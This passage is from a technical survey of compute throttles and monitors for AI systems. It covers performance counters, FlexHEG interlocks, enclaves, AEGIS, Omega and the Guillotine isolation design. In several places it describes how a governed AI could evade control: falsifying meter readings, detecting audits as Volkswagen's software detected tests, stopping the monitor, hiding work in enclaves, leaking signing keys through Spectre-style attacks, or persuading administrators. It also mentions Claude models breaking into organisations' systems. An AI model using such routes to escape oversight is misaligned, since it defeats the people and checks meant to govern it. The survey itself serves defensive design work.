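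| Source | What it can show | What the monitor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The model's weights and the state of the computation | The components that carry readings from the memory to the monitor |
| Instructions | The operations that software has asked the chip to perform | The chip, to carry out those instructions and no others |
| Network traffic | How chips divide a job between them | That the traffic has no other route, and that each message comes from the chip it names |
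| Performance counters | Operations, memory accesses and use of the links between chips | The counting circuits and the firmware that reports their values |
| Power use | The overall level and pattern of activity | The sensor, and the method for converting power into operations |

Memory is the richest source of information, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake readings that pass through several components. Nvidia's current confidential computing, which protects work on its chips from the host machine, also blocks other companies' devices from reading the memory directly. Nvidia would have to change this before a throttle could use such a device.

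Performance counters would be the cheapest option because Nvidia's H100 chip already has them. Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary because they are designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces.

Power readings are hard to falsify without physical changes, which makes them attractive against a software adversary, but they are imprecise. Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published a false-positive rate for detecting training this way.

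Combining independent sources helps because an attacker then has to falsify all of them consistently. If two readings pass through the same firmware, one flaw can make both wrong, so a power sensor outside the chip probably adds more protection than a second counter inside it. Much of this is untested. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, listed the feasibility of such measurements as an open question.

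### Counting across many chips

FlexHEG's method for counting operations across a cluster, in which every interlock keeps a separate count for each chip, produces a compute budget of a particular kind. When chip i receives data from chip j, its interlock updates its count for every chip k as follows:

Lᵢ[k] ← max(Lᵢ[k], Lⱼ[k])

The total for chip i's data is the sum of Lᵢ[k] over all k. Because the method takes the maximum, receiving the same count twice doesn't change the total.

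Each chip's total counts only work that could have influenced the data on that chip. Suppose the limit is 100 operations and two chips each perform 60 without communicating. The cluster has done 120, but neither chip has reached the limit. If one sends its results to the other, the receiving chip's interlock calculates a total of 120. It must do this before it lets the data through, or the chip could begin work on a result that already exceeds the limit. The rule therefore limits the computation that goes into any one result, and a regulator who wanted to limit the whole cluster would need another rule.

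Petrie and Aarne mention that the other chips' logs might not record the computation a chip does for messages it never sends. For example, a chip might generate many chains of reasoning, discard the failures and pass on only the successes.

The log goes at the front of the data, but when an output is long, the chip may still be computing as later parts leave. Petrie and Aarne would add a margin to the count in advance and halt the output if the chip exceeds that margin. Receivers keep the highest count instead of adding counts together, so the error from the margin doesn't build up as data passes from chip to chip.

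### Four ways to check a workload

A monitor needs only a number to enforce a budget, but to enforce a rule against training certain kinds of model, it must work out what a computation is doing. On a single chip, the computation may look like ordinary matrix multiplication whatever its purpose. Petrie and Aarne describe four approaches.

The simplest approach is to keep logs for human auditors. The device records hashes of the chip's memory at random moments, and the developer later hands over matching copies of the memory, together with the code and data that explain how each copy led to the next. This reveals a lot about the model and takes skilled engineers a long time. The audit happens after the event, so on its own it could justify withholding the next licence but couldn't stop a run in progress.

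Automatic scanning avoids both problems by classifying workloads from their power use, communication patterns and similar signals. Ansari reports 95% accuracy at identifying AI training across ten model architectures, but in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Even 95% accuracy may be too low when few jobs break the rules. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 jobs break a rule, and a classifier correctly identifies 95% of the forbidden jobs and 95% of the permitted ones. It catches 95 forbidden jobs but also flags 495 permitted ones, so about five in six alarms are false. If false alarms often cut off compute to a governed system that follows the rules, that system has more reason to interfere with the monitor.

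Adjusting the classifier's threshold reduces false alarms only by missing more violations, or the reverse. Ray proves that, for a given set of measurements, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false alarms, which no combination of classifiers using the same measurements can beat. Ray also shows that tests on an unrestricted system may not predict how well the monitor works once it starts blocking, because blocking changes what the system does next. This is a serious problem for a throttle, since every slowdown gives the governed system information about what triggers the monitor. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the classifier secret and rescanning old logs with newer versions, which may deter a covert adversary but not an overt one.

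Another option is to analyse a program's code before it runs. However, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. Suppose a classifier could always determine from the code whether a program would ever do some forbidden thing, F. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with F disabled, then does F once P has finished. The new program does F exactly when P finishes, so we could use the classifier to determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

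The theorem applies only to a classifier that must judge every program correctly, so a designer can still build one that rejects whatever it can't analyse. A job with a fixed limit on operations always ends, so running it would show how to classify it, but too late for a check in advance. Petrie and Aarne think it is unclear how much the theorem matters for AI chips, which mostly perform simple operations on large blocks of numbers.

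To get around this, they propose that the developer declare the operations and the device check the declaration. A static declaration describes the whole computation in advance. This suits a model that performs the same steps on every input, but not a "mixture of experts", which sends different inputs through different parts of the model. A dynamic declaration lists each operation as it happens. Rice's theorem is then irrelevant, because the monitor examines what the program did instead of predicting what it will do.

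The guarantee processor could verify declarations by recomputing a random sample of the declared operations. If 1% of declarations are false and it checks 300 declarations, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This requires that the governed system can't predict the sample. Detecting undeclared work requires another source of evidence, such as power use, because the sample includes only declared operations.

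Petrie and Aarne estimate that declarations also produce about 10 kilobytes of data per second for each chip, or a gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips, so no single device could keep the full record for long. Operation counts are one of the few things a device can summarise compactly as it goes along.

The remaining approach is to make the hardware available only through a restricted set of software commands. If these commands offer no way to do something, the monitor doesn't have to recognise it and won't raise false alarms about it. Developers would have to adapt their work to the restrictions. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting an existing toolkit such as PyTorch, but warn that its code may contain vulnerabilities because it wasn't written for security.

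### The Volkswagen case

Accurate instruments are of little use if a product can detect when it is being measured. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. The software's inputs included steering-wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The cars passed in the laboratory, but the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

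Independent researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) hired West Virginia University to test three diesel cars, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, with portable equipment. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) reported the results. The project award was only about $69,000, according to slides from the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019). The researchers drove routes in California and took one car on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* also describes tests of two of the cars at the California regulator's laboratory.

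On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). These figures showed that something was wrong but not what caused it. Regulators uncovered the software after the study raised the question, and the EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015, sixteen months after the university's report. By then, nearly half a million US cars had the software (Yacobucci 2015, Congressional Research Service).

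A throttle that relies on scheduled audits would have the same weakness. A governed system might recognise an audit from similarly incidental signs, and training could produce this behaviour without anyone programming it. Metering all of the system's work removes the difference between a test and ordinary use, but the meter may still be wrong. The West Virginia team could expose the discrepancy because its equipment measured the exhaust directly instead of relying on the car's computer. The closest equivalent for a throttle is probably a power sensor that the governed system can neither read nor adjust. Auditors would compare its readings with the chip's own count during ordinary work.

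## Running the monitor on the same machine: operating systems and secure enclaves

The cheapest place to run a monitor is the machine that runs the governed system. That machine's kernel already handles every system call, which is a program's request to open a file, contact another computer or start another program. A monitor in the kernel can record these calls without new hardware.

### A monitor in the kernel

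*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a monitor of this kind for supercomputing clusters that run AI agents. AEGIS has all four parts of a compliance throttle. Records of system calls are the meter, a central verifier is the monitor, the cluster's job scheduler is the actuator, and a tamper-evident log provides the evidence.

AEGIS addresses the case of an agent that has a legitimate user's credentials but follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a data file or a tool's output. Passwords and file permissions don't help, because the agent has the same permissions as its user. AEGIS therefore attaches a signed profile to each job. The profile lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, limits its running time and memory, and states whether it may share data with other agents.

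On each node (one computer in the cluster), small programs in the kernel watch six kinds of system call. A collector on the node signs a bundle of records every second and sends it to the verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also combines the reports from all the nodes, so it can detect when one agent writes data to a file and another reads it, even if neither agent looks suspicious alone.

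The scheduler's response depends on how serious the breach is. It restricts the agent's processor time and memory for a minor breach, withdraws access to shared files for a moderate one, suspends the job for a severe one, and ends the job and cancels the agent's credentials for a critical one.

Li and colleagues staged four attacks on a 256-core server, three times each, and AEGIS detected all twelve. The median delay was half a second, mostly because the test started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. Reporting every tenth of a second cut the delay to 50 milliseconds and raised the verifier's processor use from 0.04% to 0.44%. The agent typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected the attack, depending on the type of attack. Many secret keys are only 32 bytes long, so even the smallest of these leaks could contain a whole key.

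A separate test replayed the four attacks in a controlled simulation. The behavioural rules alone caught three, and adding signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks, caught all four. Removing any one of three other specialised checks also let one attack through, and a profile that restricted only file paths caught none. Four attacks provide little evidence of how AEGIS would handle a new one. AEGIS also raised no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions, but even if those actions were independent, this result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

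AEGIS also depends on the quality of its profiles. A language model can write the profile from a description of the task, but Li and colleagues recommend that people review the result where security matters. In a throttle, designers would also have to worry that the governed system, or a copy of it, might draft its own restrictions.

A compute throttle would also need a meter for arithmetic, which none of the six system calls measures. A program that already has its data in memory can calculate for hours without making any of those calls. AEGIS can limit how long a job runs, but not how many operations it performs.

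The most serious limitation of AEGIS is its security assumptions. Li and colleagues assume the adversary starts without root access (the administrator's power over a machine) and does not compromise the verifier or the scheduler. They also assume the kernel and the collector are trustworthy. These assumptions are reasonable for an agent that has merely read a malicious file, but less so for a capable governed system, given that Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in the incidents Anthropic assessed in September 2026. A system that starts without root access might acquire it, and anything that controls a node's kernel also controls what its collector reports.

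### How an enclave works

A secure enclave protects a program even from the kernel. Intel's version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), shows the steps most clearly.

An application sets aside part of its own memory as an enclave and loads the monitor's code into it. The processor then blocks all outside code, including the kernel and the hypervisor, from reading or changing that memory. According to *S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018), outside software can call the code in an enclave only through defined entry points.

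Data in the enclave is readable only inside the processor. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and, when the data returns, checks that nobody has altered it or substituted an older copy. This protects against malicious software, though physical attacks on the connection between processor and memory remain a threat.

The processor also measures the enclave at launch by computing a hash of its code and initial settings. The same code and settings give the same hash on every machine, and the processor can sign the hash so that a remote verifier can check it. However, the hash describes only the enclave's starting state, so it doesn't change if an attacker later exploits a bug in the code.

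These protections restrict what the monitor can do. Code in an SGX enclave runs at the lowest privilege level and can't make system calls directly, so it depends on outside software to reach a disk or network. Early versions of SGX also had little enclave memory. The processors that Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues used for *AccTEE* (2019) had 93 usable megabytes, and programs that needed more slowed down considerably.

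### From single programs to whole racks

Since about 2019 the industry has moved towards protecting entire virtual machines, as Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) explain in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*. AMD introduced SEV-SNP in 2020 and Intel introduced TDX in 2021. Both encrypt a virtual machine's memory and protect it from the hypervisor. Customers can run ordinary operating systems and applications inside the virtual machine without rewriting them.

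This convenience enlarges the trusted computing base to include a whole operating system. The standard design assumes that everything inside the protected area trusts everything else, so putting a monitor and the system it governs in the same confidential virtual machine protects both from the host but does not protect the monitor from the governed system. SEV-SNP partly remedies this with extra privilege levels within the virtual machine, which can keep less privileged code out of the monitor's memory.

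Measurement is also harder because a virtual machine loads drivers and programs after it starts. Thijsman and colleagues note that deployed systems, in their most basic form, provide evidence mainly about the hardware and firmware at launch. Cloud customers often get little or no evidence about software that runs afterwards.

Nvidia extended this protection to AI chips with the H100. The processor and the AI chip authenticate each other, agree on secret keys and encrypt everything that passes between them. The chip rejects requests from the host that arrive outside this encrypted channel. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) found that this protection reduced a language model's throughput by less than 3%, although the first piece of each answer took about 40% longer to arrive.

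In 2026 Nvidia extended its confidential computing to a full rack. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 AI chips with 36 ordinary processors, and VentureBeat describes it as the first rack-scale platform to protect both kinds of chip and the links between them. Nvidia calls this the third generation of the technology. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would offer the platform from the second half of the year, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported that production had started.

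The wider coverage has a drawback for a throttle. If the rack encrypts traffic between chips, a separate device on the link could see how much data passes but not its contents, unless Nvidia gave it access.

### Stopping the monitor, or hiding from it

An enclave prevents the host from altering the monitor, but the host still controls whether the monitor runs. The kernel allocates processor time and can pause an enclave at any moment. Alder and colleagues explain that the processor handles the pause and the later restart without notifying the code inside.

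*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) states that the host can refuse to schedule enclave code and that an untrusted application can refuse to run. It excludes both from its threat model, and Goltzsche and colleagues and Bodea and colleagues also exclude denial of service. This makes sense for a cloud business, since a host that won't run a hospital's program earns nothing from the hospital. But an attacker who wants to escape a throttle may be satisfied with stopping the monitor.

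An attacker can remove the limit by stopping the monitor if the chip runs until it receives a stop signal. This fails if the chip needs a continuing signal from the monitor to run, because stopping the monitor then stops the work too.

Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes a design in which a language model on an ordinary AI chip calculates a score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Code in an enclave then rules out the tokens that would lead to a forbidden action, so the model can output only the remaining ones. The enclave must also regularly confirm that its rules are current, every 60 seconds in Sharma's medical example. If it loses contact for longer than that, the agent halts.

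Sharma tested the design in a small formal model with 324 distinct states and found no violations, but has not measured it on real hardware. The design also checks only the form of an action, so it would allow a harmful action in a permitted form.

Enclaves also have trouble telling the time. When an SGX enclave requests the time, the request passes through untrusted software that can delay the answer. Goltzsche and colleagues point out that the answer is therefore only a lower bound on the current time. An enclave can confirm that at least an hour has passed since some event, but it can't confirm that less than an hour has passed, which it would need to do to enforce a permission that expires after an hour.

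If the governed system itself runs in an enclave, the protection that hides a hospital's records from a cloud company would also hide a forbidden training run from an outside monitor. Some meters also stop working. According to measurements that Hunt and colleagues cite, Intel's Skylake processors switch off certain performance-monitoring functions while enclave code runs. A throttle's designers can't easily ban enclaves for AI work, because developers have good reasons to use them, such as protecting a valuable model from theft.

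### Sandboxes that protect both sides

Cloud companies face a milder version of this problem when they bill for work inside an enclave. Goltzsche and colleagues explain that the customer has no reason to trust measurements the company takes from outside, and the company can't see measurements taken inside. Their solution, AccTEE, puts the workload and its meter in the same enclave with a barrier between them, an arrangement they call a two-way sandbox.

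The developer first translates the program into WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that confines each program to its own memory. A tool then adds instructions that count the program's work, and signs the result. The enclave checks this signature before it runs the program. The hardware protects the count from the host, and WebAssembly protects it from the workload. Both parties can inspect the enclave's published code and check its hash. The design also puts the tool that adds the counters in its own enclave, but the prototype does not.

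AccTEE keeps its overhead low by combining updates to the instruction count. Suppose a program runs block A (3 instructions), then either B (2) or C (5), then D (4). The total is 9 through B or 12 through C. Instead of updating the count in all four blocks, AccTEE can add 3 in C and 9 in D, which gives the same totals.

For some loops, AccTEE updates the count only once, after the last repetition. This works for billing, but a throttle must stop the work before it exceeds the budget, and a long loop could go far past the limit before the count changed. A throttle would have to count inside the loop or calculate the number of repetitions beforehand. Counting inside the loop could slow the program considerably. For one image classifier, counting in every block increased the running time by 34%, compared with 3% when AccTEE moved the counting out of loops.

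AccTEE solves part of the availability problem. Its counting instructions are part of the workload's code, so a host can't pause the counting and let the workload continue.

S-FaaS, the design by Alder and colleagues, measures time instead of instructions. One thread in the enclave does the work while another counts in a continuous loop, and a feature of Intel processors keeps the two synchronised when the host interrupts them. Goltzsche and colleagues object that the counting thread doubles the processor time used and that the workload can have only one thread. They also criticise *VeriCount*, another accounting system for SGX, for relying on the enclave's clock, since a dishonest host could inflate the bill by causing delays. *Stockade* (2021) proposes hardware changes, including a neutral monitor enclave that would record file and network use for both sides.

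All four designs assume that the cloud company gains if the count is too high and the customer gains if it is too low, so each has a reason to expose the other's cheating. Under a throttle, the operator and the governed system may both gain from a low count. If so, a regulator can't rely on either of them and has to audit the enclave's code itself.

Ryoan comes closer to this situation because Hunt and colleagues assume that the workload and the host may be working together. To stop an untrusted program from leaking a user's data to the host, they confine the program within an enclave and control everything it sends out. For example, the size of the output depends only on the size of the input, so the program can't send a message by varying the output's size. After each request, Ryoan erases what the program has stored about that request.

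A throttle could use such confinement to limit what a governed system tells an accomplice. But erasing the system's memory after every request would rule out the long projects people use agents for. Ryoan also does not count resources, and Hunt and colleagues do not claim to prevent leaks through execution time or shared parts of the processor.

The measured costs vary widely, partly because the comparisons differ.

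| Design | Slowdown | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| AccTEE, counting only | 4% on average, 10% at most | The same program in an enclave without counting |
| AccTEE's enclave and WebAssembly, without counting | 110% on average | The program running normally |
| S-FaaS, measurement only | Less than 6.3% | The same benchmarks without measurement |
| VeriCount, measurement only | 3.62% on average | SGX programs without accounting |
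| Ryoan, complete | 27% (images) to 419% (health data) | The program running normally |

The counting therefore takes little computation, and most of the overhead comes from the protection around it. Ryoan's figures include estimates, because Hunt and colleagues emulated some SGX features that their laptop lacked. None of these figures covers AI chips, where most of a large model's computation happens. A throttle based on AccTEE would need an equivalent way to add counters to the programs those chips run.

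Thijsman and colleagues apply the idea to confidential virtual machines. Their design, 2cVM, runs each participant's code as a separate WebAssembly component in an AMD SEV-SNP machine. A manifest, which nobody can change while the virtual machine is running, lists the participants, the channels they may use to exchange data and the outputs they may release. The slowdown ranges from negligible for programs that read memory in order to roughly a factor of two for those that jump around in it. For a throttle, a fixed manifest would prevent the governed system from expanding its own permissions, but a regulator who wanted to tighten the rules would have to wait for a restart.

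### Omega

Omega, which Bodea and colleagues built, applies these ideas to AI agents. It runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine and uses three of SEV-SNP's privilege levels to separate the software inside. A small trusted monitor runs at the highest level, the software that manages the agents and checks their actions runs at the next, and the agents and the language model run at the lowest.

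An agent in Omega has no direct network access. To use a tool or contact another agent, it must send a request to the managing software, which checks the request against fixed rules and either forwards it or returns an error. A rule might allow an agent to buy an item from an approved shop, but only once. The checks happen outside the agent's context (the instructions and text it works from), so a malicious instruction that takes over the agent does not affect the checks. Fixed rules also avoid a problem with one of Anthropic's monitors, which was swayed by a model's reasoning.

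Bodea and colleagues tested Omega against five kinds of attack, such as tricking an agent into sending secret keys to a stranger. Without Omega's rules, the attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts. With them, none succeeded, although for one kind the protection was to ask the user for confirmation. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a request to the language model. The researchers had written rules to suit each attack, so the test shows that Omega enforces its rules reliably, but not that anyone would think of the right rules in advance.

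Blocking an attack did not fully restore the agent's usefulness. The best of three models made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal conditions and 71.2% when its context contained a malicious instruction. Enforcing the rules raised the latter figure only to 81%, because the agent sometimes failed to return to its task after an error message. A throttle could similarly disrupt legitimate work when it blocks a request.

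The prototype also lacks the separation by privilege level, which Bodea and colleagues estimated from a separate measurement would add at most 0.03% to the running time. The attacks therefore tested the rules but not the barrier that should keep an agent from tampering with the software that checks them. A governed system with a reason to interfere would put far more pressure on that barrier than these attacks did, since they only tried to mislead the agent.

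Omega's rules mainly cover tools and other agents, because agents act through them. For a compute throttle, requests to the language model would matter more, because they use most of the computing power. Those requests already pass through the managing software, so a designer could probably add a budget there fairly easily. The model runs inside the same virtual machine as Omega, so a host that shut down Omega would also shut down the model. An operator with a copy of the model could still run it without Omega on another machine, unless that machine's chips ran only approved software.

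## Giving the monitor its own hardware

Privilege levels and enclaves stop a governed system from accessing the monitor's memory, but the two programs still run on the same processor, and each leaves traces in it. A processor stores recently used data in caches, small memories much faster than the main one. It also has branch predictors, circuits that use a program's past behaviour to predict what it will do next. A program that shares these parts with another can sometimes infer what the other has been doing, for instance from how quickly the cache returns data.

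*Spectre Attacks* (2018) showed that this leakage can expose secrets. To save time, a processor starts work on the instructions it predicts a program will reach, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences against Spectre, explains that the processor undoes every effect a programmer can normally see, but not the changes that the discarded work made to the cache. Designers had assumed that this work left nothing for an attacker to find. The attack requires only the ability to run code on the machine, which a governed system already has.

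*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that software alone could breach Intel's SGX enclaves, which many people had believed were safe from such attacks. The attack needed no flaw in the enclave's code and did not necessarily require control of the kernel. The researchers extracted the secret keys that Intel's processors use to prove that an enclave is genuine, a weakness that affected millions of devices. According to their website, also called *Foreshadow*, Intel then found related flaws that might let one virtual machine read data belonging to another, or to the hypervisor beneath them. The existing Spectre defences did not stop Foreshadow. Fixing it required new microcode (low-level instructions inside the processor) and updates to operating systems and hypervisors.

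Researchers are still finding gaps of this kind. In September 2025 a team at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that leaks memory across the boundary between a virtual machine and its host. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* attributes the leak to incomplete separation of the two sides' branch predictions. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) said existing defences could address the problem and that Intel engineers were working with Linux to apply them.

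These attacks let a program read secrets but not change anything directly, though that may be enough to defeat a throttle. A governed system that learned which operations the monitor was about to recheck could report those accurately and falsify the rest. If it obtained the monitor's signing key, it could forge the evidence that goes to the regulator.

The obvious remedy is to give the monitor its own processor. Cloud companies can't easily do this for their customers because, as *Time Protection* (2018) explains, their business depends on using every machine as fully as possible. It is easier for a throttle's designer, because one small processor for the monitor costs far less than a separate processor for every customer. Giving the monitor only its own core (one of the several processing units on a chip) may not be enough, because cores often share a large cache, and researchers have demonstrated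 leaks through that too.

### Monitors on separate processors

People were putting monitors on separate processors long before Spectre, for the simpler reason that an intruder who controls the kernel can disable any monitor that depends on it. *Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) described a monitor on a plug-in card. The card read the computer's memory without going through the kernel, computed hashes of the kernel's code and of an important table, and compared them with hashes it had taken when the machine was presumed clean. It reported any difference to a second machine over its own cable.

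Copilot detected all 12 rootkits that its designers tried, each within 30 seconds. (A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence, often by altering the kernel.) Checking every 30 seconds slowed a web server by 0.84%, every 5 seconds by 3.8%, and continuously by 13.5%.

A 30-second gap between checks would hardly matter for a large compute budget. If 100,000 chips each perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, they perform 6 × 10²¹ in 30 seconds, which is 0.006% of a 10²⁶ limit. Tampering is a bigger concern, because Copilot could miss a change that an intruder reversed before the next check. Petroni and colleagues suggested making the intervals random so that an intruder could not reliably time such a change.

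Copilot's other limitations came from its position outside the processor. The card could read main memory but not the processor's registers (which hold the values it is working on) or its caches. It also couldn't pause the processor, so it sometimes read data halfway through a change, and it could never guarantee that forbidden code hadn't run.

Later designs tried to give the monitor more information or a better position. Chevalier, Plaquin and colleagues (2018) modified the code on the main processor to report its behaviour to a monitor on a separate processor, which helped the monitor interpret what was happening. This suits their purpose of protecting a manufacturer's firmware, but it suits a throttle less well because the governed system might gain control of the code that sends the reports. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management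 Engine*, ran their monitor on a processor that Intel already builds into many of its products, so they didn't have to add one.

Amazon has taken separation furthest in commercial use with its Nitro system. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how the system moves networking, storage and management off the main processors and onto separate cards with their own processors and firmware. The Nitro Security Chip controls the physical reset pins of the server's main board. It holds the main processors in reset until the primary card has checked the server's firmware, and it stops them from altering that firmware later. This protection works even when a customer rents a whole machine with no hypervisor and controls everything on its main processors.

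Nitro is therefore a widely deployed example of hardware that protects itself from the workload, and its reset control resembles a throttle's actuator. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro's components also wait for commands and never start outbound communication, so an unexpected message from the hypervisor is a sign of trouble.

However, the Nitro cards couldn't inspect a governed system's calculations, though they could count the data it sends or stores. AWS (2026) states that no system or person has a way to read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Relying on Nitro also requires trusting its operator, Amazon, which a regulator may not want to do.

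### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a more thorough separation, with the AI model itself as the stated adversary. It assumes that a deployed model may study the system that confines it to find a way out, and may try to improve itself without limit. The paper, presented at a 2025 workshop on operating systems, describes a design and includes no prototype or performance measurements.

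The design divides a machine's processor cores into two groups. Model cores run only the model's code, and hypervisor cores run only the monitoring software. Each group has its own caches and main memory, and no wires connect the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. This removes the shared hardware that Spectre and Foreshadow relied on, so designers don't need to fix such flaws one at a time.

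The hypervisor cores control the model cores over buses that only the hypervisor cores can use. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read or change its registers, run it one instruction at a time, clear its caches and branch predictors, or switch it off. Once it has paused a core, it can also read and write that core's memory. This solves two of Copilot's problems, since the monitor can read the registers and the data can't change during the read.

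The hypervisor can also prevent model cores from creating or altering executable code in memory, so that a model can't rewrite its own software. This would be awkward for current AI agents, which routinely write and run programs and would probably have to run them on another machine.

A model core has no direct access to networks, disks or AI chips. To use one, it writes a request into a small area of memory it shares with the hypervisor core, then signals that core. The hypervisor core examines the request, operates the device itself if the request is acceptable, and puts the result in the shared memory. A filter limits how often signals arrive, so a model can't overwhelm the hypervisor core. A bug in the code that reads the requests could still let the model break into the hypervisor core, so Mickens and colleagues want a mathematical proof that the hypervisor's software is correct.

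This arrangement would suit a compute throttle because AI chips do most of a model's calculations, and every job for them has to pass through the hypervisor. The hypervisor could count the jobs and refuse any that exceeded a budget. But the separation applies mainly to ordinary processor cores. Mickens and colleagues say much less about what happens inside the AI chips, and they don't estimate how much passing through the hypervisor would slow each job.

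Guillotine has six isolation levels:

1. Standard: the model can use its inputs and outputs under the normal checks.
2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs.
3. Severed: the model can't use any device, but its cores stay on so that the hypervisor can examine them.
4. Offline: all the cores lose power, and machinery disconnects the network and power cables in a way that people can reverse.
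5. Decapitation: the same as offline, except that the machinery damages the cables and somebody has to replace them.
6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment.

Only probation resembles a gradual throttle. Severing already stops most of a model's computation, because the AI chips count as devices.

Seven administrators control these levels from a separate console. At least five must agree to loosen the isolation, while three can tighten it. The monitoring software can also tighten it but can't loosen it. A model would have to persuade five administrators to gain more freedom. It would also need five to prevent the administrators from tightening the isolation, since if it had only four, the other three could still act. If the model had an independent 20% chance of persuading each administrator, it would persuade at least five about 0.5% of the time. But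 the chances probably aren't independent, because an argument that persuades one administrator may persuade the others. The rule also lets any three administrators shut down a model that has done nothing wrong.

The console and the hypervisor cores regularly exchange signals called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline. An attacker who disables the monitor or cuts its connection therefore stops the model as well, although an ordinary fault would do the same.

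The largest gap is the detector, which decides whether a model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues treat it as a black box. They mention several existing techniques it might use, such as filtering suspicious prompts or interrupting the model when its internal activity looks dangerous, but they don't choose or test one. But the detector is part of the trusted computing base, and if it were itself a large AI model, it would fail Anderson's requirement that people can test a monitor completely. Separate hardware would protect the detector's decisions from interference but wouldn't make them more accurate.

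Guillotine is also poorly suited to large training runs. Mickens and colleagues designed it for models that have finished training. Each Guillotine hypervisor refuses connections from others so that models can't work together to improve themselves, but a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly.

### The guarantee processor and the interlock

FlexHEG is better suited to training because its devices are designed to work together across a cluster. It also treats the chip's owner as a possible adversary, whereas Guillotine partly trusts its administrators. FlexHEG's guarantee processor is a separate computer with its own clock, its own source of random numbers and the circuits it needs to sign certificates. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for security hardware.

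Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, enough to repeat the work of one of the chip's 192 main processing units and so recheck roughly 0.5% of its operations. They estimate that designing the processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and taking a majority vote, although one compromised supplier might then be able to sabotage the chip.

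A guarantee processor that only observes the chip may, like Copilot, receive misleading information or detect a violation too late. The interlock is meant to prevent this. In the full design, everything that enters the chip passes through the interlock, so the guarantee processor can hold data back until it has finished a check.

The interlock also lets the guarantee processor monitor what enters and leaves the AI chip without relying on the chip's internal workings. This would make the design easier to adapt to chips whose makers keep the details secret. The processor can't observe the calculations in between, so counting operations depends on other measurements.

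The interlock uses encryption to control which chips work together. Before a job starts, the developer declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then looks up the public keys of the devices it will send to, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority. The authority can refuse or set a time or bandwidth limit. The processor generates a random key for its outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, only to the approved devices. A chip outside the approved group can intercept the data but can't read it. A regulator could use this to cap the number of chips in a training run.

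Each sender uses one key for all its recipients, because AI jobs often send the same data to many chips at once. As a result, an attacker who breaks into one device can read or forge messages from every sender whose key that device holds. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with a private key that they never share, which would expose forgeries afterwards.

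Encrypting this much data takes a lot of computation. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost as if Nvidia's H100 chip had to do the work itself. The encryption takes about 50 operations per byte, and checking that nobody has altered the data takes another 25. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so the share of its capacity that encryption would use is

bandwidth in bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

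| Traffic to encrypt | Bandwidth | Share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between AI chips | 900 GB per second | about 3% |
| The chip's own memory | 3,000 GB per second | about 11% |
| PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the computer | 128 GB per second | about 0.5% |

The printed PCIe calculation mistakenly uses the memory bandwidth, but the correct figure of 128 GB per second gives the stated result. All three results are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits could reduce them.

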